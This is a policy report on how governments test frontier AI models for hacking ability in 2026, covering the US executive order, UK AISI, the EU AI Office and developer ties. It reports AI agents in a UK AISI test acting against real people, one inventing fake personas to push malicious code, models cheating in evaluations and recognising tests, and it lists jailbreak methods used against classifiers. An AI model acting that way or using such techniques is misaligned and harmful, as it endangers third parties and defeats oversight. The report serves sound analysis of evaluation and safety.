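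The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before a model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. News reports often describe this as up to 30 days before release, without specifying which release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and hospitals on 1 June and to everyone else on 1 July, the government could have access from 2 May, about two months before the public. That would leave far more than 30 days to repair vulnerable software, provided that developers choose to release their models in stages.

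The third part responded to events in April, when Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos Preview. The order lets the government take part in that choice. Elsewhere, it gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need covered models to defend themselves. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the plan but warned that officials could use this power, along with a benchmark the public cannot see, to pick winners and losers.

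Clause (c) rules out using section 3 to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and release its model over the government's objections. But the clause limits only section 3, so the government kept the powers it already had under other laws, and it used one of them within two weeks.

### The reasons for the arrangement and the objections to it

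The administration argued in section 1 of the order that advanced AI raises national security problems that several agencies must handle together, and that the government should work with industry instead of burdening it. Officials told Gold that spreading the work across departments suits a technology that affects so many industries. Some in Washington also defended the loose arrangement as a way to stay flexible, since fixed rules could soon be outdated.

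There is a reasonable practical case for the NSA, rather than NIST, setting the threshold. The NSA has experience of both attack and defence, so it should be well placed to tell whether a model offers attackers something new. A threshold based on real attacks may also depend on secrets that a civilian agency could not easily handle.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is critical of the administration, doubted in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the chosen agencies could do the work. It reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI risks in general. The NSA had avoided deep cuts, although the administration had removed some of its leaders in 2025.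 If that assessment is fair, the NSA was the strongest of the three lead agencies partly because the government had weakened CISA.

The Brennan Center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished, or if the testers disagreed with the developer about a flaw. The order has no procedure for either case. In principle the developer could go ahead, but it might not feel free to, because companies had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

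The order also relied on existing budgets and left unclear what resources the agencies would have for building a benchmark, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. The briefing also warned that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers.

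Some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. The Journal considered the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between the two in mid-June.

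### A memorandum and an export ban

On 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to cooperate with developers so that agency staff can widely use the most capable models. It also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. The NSA is to do this through its AI Security Center, and the work can include joint testing and research.

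Within four days, the NSA had acquired two new tasks. Under the executive order, it sets the threshold at which a model's hacking ability calls for special handling. Under the memorandum, it helps developers protect their models, while national security agencies, including the NSA, seek to use them more widely. The NSA's staff may learn more about a model by working with it in several ways, but they also have more than one reason to want access.

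The limits of the voluntary approach became clear on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Another company had apparently told the government about a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Anthropic called the order overblown and not grounded in technical facts. Gold reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to partners that officials had approved. The companies and the government later settled both disputes, and the models went on general release.

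Both decisions came before the NSA's classified process existed. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer nevertheless concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on a decision that emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Moving formal authority from CAISI to the NSA would not by itself ensure that evaluations have more influence in the future.

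### What the August framework contains

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed a group of companies the next day but did not publish the text, so the following details come from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

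The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but not open-weight models. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). This is puzzling because the executive order makes coverage depend on a threshold of cyber capability. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that has not seen it cannot tell whether its next model will be covered.

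Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Results from testing a nearly finished model apply to something very like the product, but testers find any serious problem when the developer has a launch date and less room to make changes. Even so, 30 days would be generous compared with the four days UK AISI spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which earlier proposals for regulating AI have tended to leave out. But the phrase could also mean government employees, which would fit the executive order's call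 for protection against insider risk when the government gets access to a model.

Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. That could bring in more expertise and prevent one agency from controlling the result, but it could also make it hard to know who is responsible for a mistake. The White House had not settled the roles of NIST and CISA in the evaluations by 12 August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

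A White House official would not say how the government would disclose results, which metrics it would use or when testing would begin, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Officials had not named the trusted partners or said whether they could include foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose testers also want access to models before release.

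Participation relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to a person familiar with the discussions quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Large developers that sell to federal agencies have a strong reason to want the government's favor. The incentive is weaker for companies that were not in the discussions. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry expected firms that had not been briefed to stay out because they knew too little about the terms.

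Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it would prove more burdensome than Biden's policy. Democratic representative Lori Trahan objected to the NSA's prominence and argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Both objected that officials could exercise power over developers without public rules, though Thierer wanted less government control and Trahan wanted it to be more accountable.

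### CAISI after the order

CAISI stayed open and kept testing models and working with other agencies, although in June the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head.

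The executive order had settled who would set the threshold but not who would test models, and officials were still arguing about testing in late August. Gold's sources said that some in the administration wanted to route it through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. CAISI had only about 30 employees and about $15 million in funding for the year, a third of it from a temporary loan.

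On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which led to CAISI being renamed CAISSI. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance again emphasized cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

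Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In May, Cairncross's staff had proposed putting an evaluation center in Clayton's office. The force gives the head of the intelligence community a leading place in AI policy, which section 3 of the June order had not. But it does not revive the May plan, at least as Trump described it. He said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

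On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story attributes this to two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and an informal request does not legally transfer the center. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, which still had no permanent leader.

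Critics of the new arrangement worried that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a center that gains influence by working closely with the White House may find it harder to report findings the White House dislikes.

In late November NIST still described CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial systems. It gave CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cyber capabilities, and said CAISI would work with the intelligence community on methods and assessments. The civilian testers and the NSA formally have separate jobs, but both need access to the same unreleased models, often in the same few weeks before launch.

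## How do Britain and other countries run their tests?

Britain settled early on a single civilian tester, UK AISI, which has done the job since November 2023 from inside DSIT, the science and technology ministry. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, set the institute's focus on the most advanced AI, so that progress would not catch the country off guard, and included both safety and security in its scope.

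### A civilian institute with intelligence links

AISI's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Two years later, the institute had roughly 100 employees in total. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top technical people to government for less pay than companies offer and finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment evaluations.

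Some of the institute's people have come from GCHQ. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, sat on the advisory board of the government taskforce that became the institute. Adam Beaumont, who was running the institute at the end of 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The current director, Henry de Zoete, previously advised the prime minister on AI.

AISI's day-to-day work with the NCSC is better documented. In 2025 the two examined whether companies' methods for taking in reports of software flaws would also suit reports of ways around AI safeguards. In 2026 they published joint work on how defenders can use frontier AI. The NCSC also helped review the design of the Zero Energy range and helped AISI tighten its security after an incident in July 2026.

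AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security knowledge in their tests that other evaluators lack. The published examples fit that argument, since they show the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, advising on tests and security. They do not show GCHQ choosing the tests or approving the results. In Britain, a civilian body runs the tests and the NCSC advises, whereas in the United States the NSA's director sets the threshold and NIST advises on the benchmark.

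### No power to demand a model

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not seek to mandate requirements but hoped to help industry agree on good practice.

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan, and a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy did not stop UK AISI from publishing results on Mythos Preview in April,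 six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to a group of American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so at least one developer resumed giving it early access.

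A British law might not have prevented the interruption. American companies would have had to choose between a legal demand from Britain and a request from their own government, and they have more to lose by refusing their own government. A law would be more useful against a company that simply preferred not to be tested.

### What the institute publishes

UK AISI doesn't publish a report on every model it tests. Raconteur, a business publication, counted two detailed evaluations published by the institute, which had by then tested 22 models without naming them. Those tests involved 1.8 million attempts to get past safeguards or make models do something illicit, and all 22 models proved vulnerable.

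The institute puts some of its findings into summaries instead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations to describe how fast abilities are growing. Summaries let the institute use results that companies might not want it to publish under their names. But readers can't check the result for a particular model or tell which developer has the weakest safeguards.

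AISI has named more models in 2026, at least in its cyber work. It published separate reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes AISI's report in December that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range. AISI has also published awkward findings about its own methods, reporting on 21 July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

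### The July 2026 incident

A week later, on 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and discovered a worse problem. AI agents, which are models working through a long task on their own, had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August.

The agents were supposed to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, the agents took unauthorised actions, 19 in total.

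| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

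Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some runs also contained a mistake in the task description that led the agent to believe it could not succeed legitimately, but the model sometimes went out of bounds even when it had all the information it needed.

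UK AISI named both models involved in the incident, gave the counts and listed its own errors. It had not told the agents to stay off outside systems, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. UK AISI disclosed this even though it had reasons to say as little as possible. Its own choices had contributed to the incident, and it depends on the goodwill of the two companies whose models were involved.

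The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Later that day, it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the NCSC and other authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. The institute had some warning that agents could surprise it. In April, it had described how an agent in one of its isolated test environments worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the operators.

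Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier approved of the lessons the institute drew and called its staff "a good group". The disclosure counts in the institute's favour, though it is not a perfect test of candour. Much of the evidence was on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and outsiders had already seen some of it, so the institute would have found it hard to keep the incident quiet. A serious mistake that left no trace outside its own computers would be a harder test.

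### What the October investigation found

On 23 October UK AISI published a longer study of why Mythos 5 behaved this way. A central question was whether the model believed the people it targeted were part of the simulation, as it had sometimes stated during the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model carry on in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking the maintainer would cause harm.

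After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Instructions like this would normally come from the user or operator, not from a summary, so the model might obey them more reliably in practice.

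Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst of the six. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

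The study is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it was confused. When asked, the model could often give the right answer, but it frequently attacked without considering harm, or gave poor reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not test this explanation, and doing so would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

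A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in this part of the study, but it also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic over whether newer models had improved through better training or had become better at recognising tests. The institute thinks awareness may explain part of the improvement. It left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because that model recognised simulations too often for the researchers to trust the results.

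UK AISI and Anthropic shared findings during their investigations but published separate reports on the same day. Only a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The institute was also giving the transcripts to the non-profit METR for an independent review. An outside review is valuable because the institute was otherwise investigating its own mistake alongside the company that made the model.

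### What the institute changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most of its testing after a pause of about nine weeks.

The UK AISI reported that it had made all three changes it promised. It said it had tightened control over what agents can reach on the internet, started monitoring evaluations while they run, and reviewed how it designs tests. The review includes checking that a model can solve the task in the intended way. Internet access used to be standard in the institute's cyber tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

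The investigation gives a reason to rely more on blocking the connection than on monitoring the model's reasoning. Blocking works whatever the model believes, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may miss an attack if the model has convinced itself that its target is imaginary. In Anthropic's own incident, its monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

Tighter controls also have a drawback, since a model without internet access may do worse in a test than it would in the real world. The two Astra models beat Zero Energy despite this restriction, but if a model narrowly failed under the same conditions, it would be harder to tell whether it could have succeeded with internet access.

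### The EU's legal powers

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

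For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through the model's ordinary software interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The office's remit clearly includes hacking. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists cyber offence as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations are binding. Under the code, developers should also give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code doesn't specify how much access or time is appropriate.

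The office's powers are less useful for getting early access to models. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. A company that first releases a model to a few American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, can argue that the model has not yet reached the European market. In April, before the enforcement powers took effect, UK AISI had Mythos Preview for safety testing, but no EU body did.

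UK AISI can see a model before launch if the developer agrees, while the AI Office can insist on seeing it once it is on sale. The AI Office's access is better for checking whether a company has kept its promises, but it gives defenders less time to repair their software because attackers may already be able to use the model.

### The international network

Nine countries and the EU cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

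The network also runs joint testing exercises. One that AISI described in July 2025 tested AI agents for risks including fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. It was mainly meant to improve methods for testing agents, not to decide whether a particular model was dangerous.

That work is useful because two institutes could test the same model and get different results only because one allowed it ten times as many tokens. Shared software also helps. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. But an institute also needs access to the model, and the network cannot require a company to provide it.

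### China's evaluators

China is not a member of the network. It divides the work among several state-linked bodies, of which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most power. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator can therefore delay a release, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do.

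The technical standard behind the assessment, however, deals mostly with what a chatbot tells its users, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks.

Other bodies test for dangerous abilities more directly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs AI safety benchmarks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and foreign models for hacking ability, and reported in July 2025 that none had crossed even the lower of its two warning lines for cyber offence. The report came nine months before Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to what the laboratory would find today.

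The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in early 2025, represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and research institutes and, unlike UK AISI, has no large testing staff of its own. A foreign government that wanted to compare cyber results with China would have to find out which of these bodies had run the relevant tests and whether that body could share the results.

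### Do governments accept each other's results?

Britain and the United States have cooperated most closely. They agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share research and exchange staff. That November they published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1.

The next joint assessment on UK AISI's list of publications came in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a Chinese model that trailed the best American ones. The institutes still worked together after the White House restricted CAISI's publications in June, but they no longer seemed to be publishing joint results on unreleased American models, for which an early warning would be most valuable.

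In a joint evaluation, each government takes part and can check the work. Accepting another country's result would mean acting on it without repeating the test, for example if the United States relied on a British finding. In September, the White House instead asked for American agencies to test each model first. Its stated reason was that it wanted time to secure American systems, which a British evaluation would not have provided, however good it was.

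The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence more closely than almost any other governments. In June 2026 their agencies jointly warned that AI models with advanced hacking abilities would be widely available within months, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. The agencies advised organisations to patch faster, replace old systems and plan for attacks. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and the acting director of CISA signed for the United States.

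The statement shows that five governments could agree on where the technology was heading, but it is weak evidence that they accept each other's test results. The agencies did not specifically cite classified sources, and CyberScoop noted that much of their reasoning matched what independent experts had been saying for months, so the agencies could have reached the same conclusion from public information. Three months later, the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models from a Five Eyes partner.

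A government that wanted to rely on a foreign result would need to know which version of the model the testers had, how long they spent and what tools they used. It would also want to see the tasks, which testers prefer to keep private. Close allies might share all this in confidence. Britain made agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026, and the agreement with Australia includes sharing research findings.

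Most of the network's members have less access to unreleased models than Britain does. They can test a model after its launch or rely on what the British and American institutes choose to tell them.

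## What ties government evaluators and developers together?

Britain and the United States can test unreleased models only because a few companies let them. The companies get expertise and credibility in return, and each side can put pressure on the other.

### What each side supplies

A developer's most valuable contribution is access that no customer gets. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and its internal guidance on what counts as misuse. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied live scores from its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for harmful content. A tester who sees the score change with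 each new wording can improve an attack much faster than an outsider who sees only refusals.

Testers' inside access makes the results harder to interpret, because most criminals may be unable to carry out an attack that depends on it. The number of flaws testers find is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public was, though the developer still learns what to repair.

Developers can also supply people and computing power. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside US government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

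Governments contribute knowledge that companies struggle to get elsewhere. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in May 2026 that technology companies could not carry out national security evaluations on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In the clearest example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, worked with Anthropic on a classifier to prevent nuclear misuse, and Anthropic now runs it on Claude's traffic. The government's advantage is probably smaller in cybersecurity, where private firms also track real attackers.

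Government testing also makes a product more credible. When the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company cited the government's own testing to argue against the decision. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government and UK AISI had helped test the model's safeguards before launch.

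### The American agreements

CAISI's predecessor announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all the leading developers.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Agreements in May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said when it announced them that evaluators from other parts of the government could take part in the testing through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

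The announcement left out the terms that matter most for independence: whether a developer could review or block a report, who had to keep what confidential, and how long the government could keep a model. It also did not list which clauses of the older agreements had changed.

Rules on keeping tested models matter for two reasons. A model without safeguards would be worth stealing, so a developer will want the government to keep it only briefly after testing. But if nobody keeps the version that CAISI tested, nobody can check the result later.

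Developers have good reasons to keep technical details confidential, but those reasons don't apply to a clause on whether the developer can stop a report, since publishing the clause would reveal nothing about the model. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, urged CAISI to publish what it was testing for, "not just who it's testing with".

### Flaws that joint testing found in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described what the two institutes had found in their products. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI quickly fixed them. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand its design, but CAISI attacked the released version, so customers could already have been using the product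 when CAISI found the flaws.

Most of the other findings concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that works on only one.

Government testers found they could get past Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text, a weakness Anthropic then patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch for one encoding would have left similar attacks open. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built a system that automatically turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

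UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse ran from May to August 2025. The two teams met about once a week, and each time OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI corrected configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, retrained classifiers, and changed how it enforced its policies. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

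This is good evidence that joint testing improves products, but weaker evidence that the evaluators are independent, because the companies wrote the public accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no technical details and sent readers to the companies' posts, as did the AI Security Institute. Accounts of the ChatGPT Agent case even differ on who first mistakenly thought the flaws were useless to attackers. OpenAI wrote that it was CAISI, while CyberScoop reported that it was OpenAI's engineers. CyberScoop may have misread OpenAI's post, but a report from CAISI would have settled the question.

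### Access, jobs and computing power

A developer can end this cooperation by not sending its next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

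Four weeks earlier, UK AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's attacks on real people and organisations. Ticong pointed out how close together the two events were, but American pressure is a more likely explanation than revenge for the institute's candour. Stan reported that the White House had asked to test models before Britain did, and Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government to give more organisations access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident.

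That explanation is also incomplete. At about the same time, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, so the US government was not keeping every new American model from Britain. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain does not seem to have been a special case. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got the older Mythos 5 only after months of talks and still did not have Mythos 5.1.

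After the White House reversed its position in October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he acknowledged that a country relying on "someone else's technology" could not assume that any arrangement would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

This dependence can affect an evaluator's work even if the developer makes no threats. A manager who wants access to the next model may soften a sentence in a report or put off an awkward test, and outsiders would never see the earlier draft.

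Staff who move between developers and government evaluators also tie the two together. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. UK AISI recruits from technology companies, and CAISI briefly had a former Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, as its director. Someone with this background knows where to look for weaknesses but may also have friends at their former company, own shares in it or hope to work there again.

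UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic, but selling shares removes only the financial interest. A waiting period before evaluators could join a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would make recruitment harder for institutes that already pay less than developers do.

Anthropic has offered to have its staff work alongside US evaluators, which would create a closer tie because those employees would stay on the company's payroll during the test. They could fix technical problems quickly, which matters when testers have only a few days. They might also learn which attacks work and steer the testers away from others. CAISI could limit this risk by choosing the tests and writing up the results without Anthropic's staff. Private auditors paid by developers have a more direct conflict of interest.

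When a developer gives government testers free computing power and sets their token allowance, it also limits how much of the model's ability they can bring out.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government buys AI models as well as testing them. Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this language, and the company refused.

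On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

The Pentagon had made parallel designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The results conflicted.

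| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in California | Early ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| Late August | Federal court in California | Found the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found "unlawful retaliation". In Washington, the government's lawyer had suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department could simply stop buying from a company it did not trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The appeals court sided with the government.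 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work.

The dispute was about contracts, not hacking ability, and a cyber evaluation could not have resolved it. The court accepted the concern about what Anthropic might later do to Claude, and testing the current version cannot rule that out.

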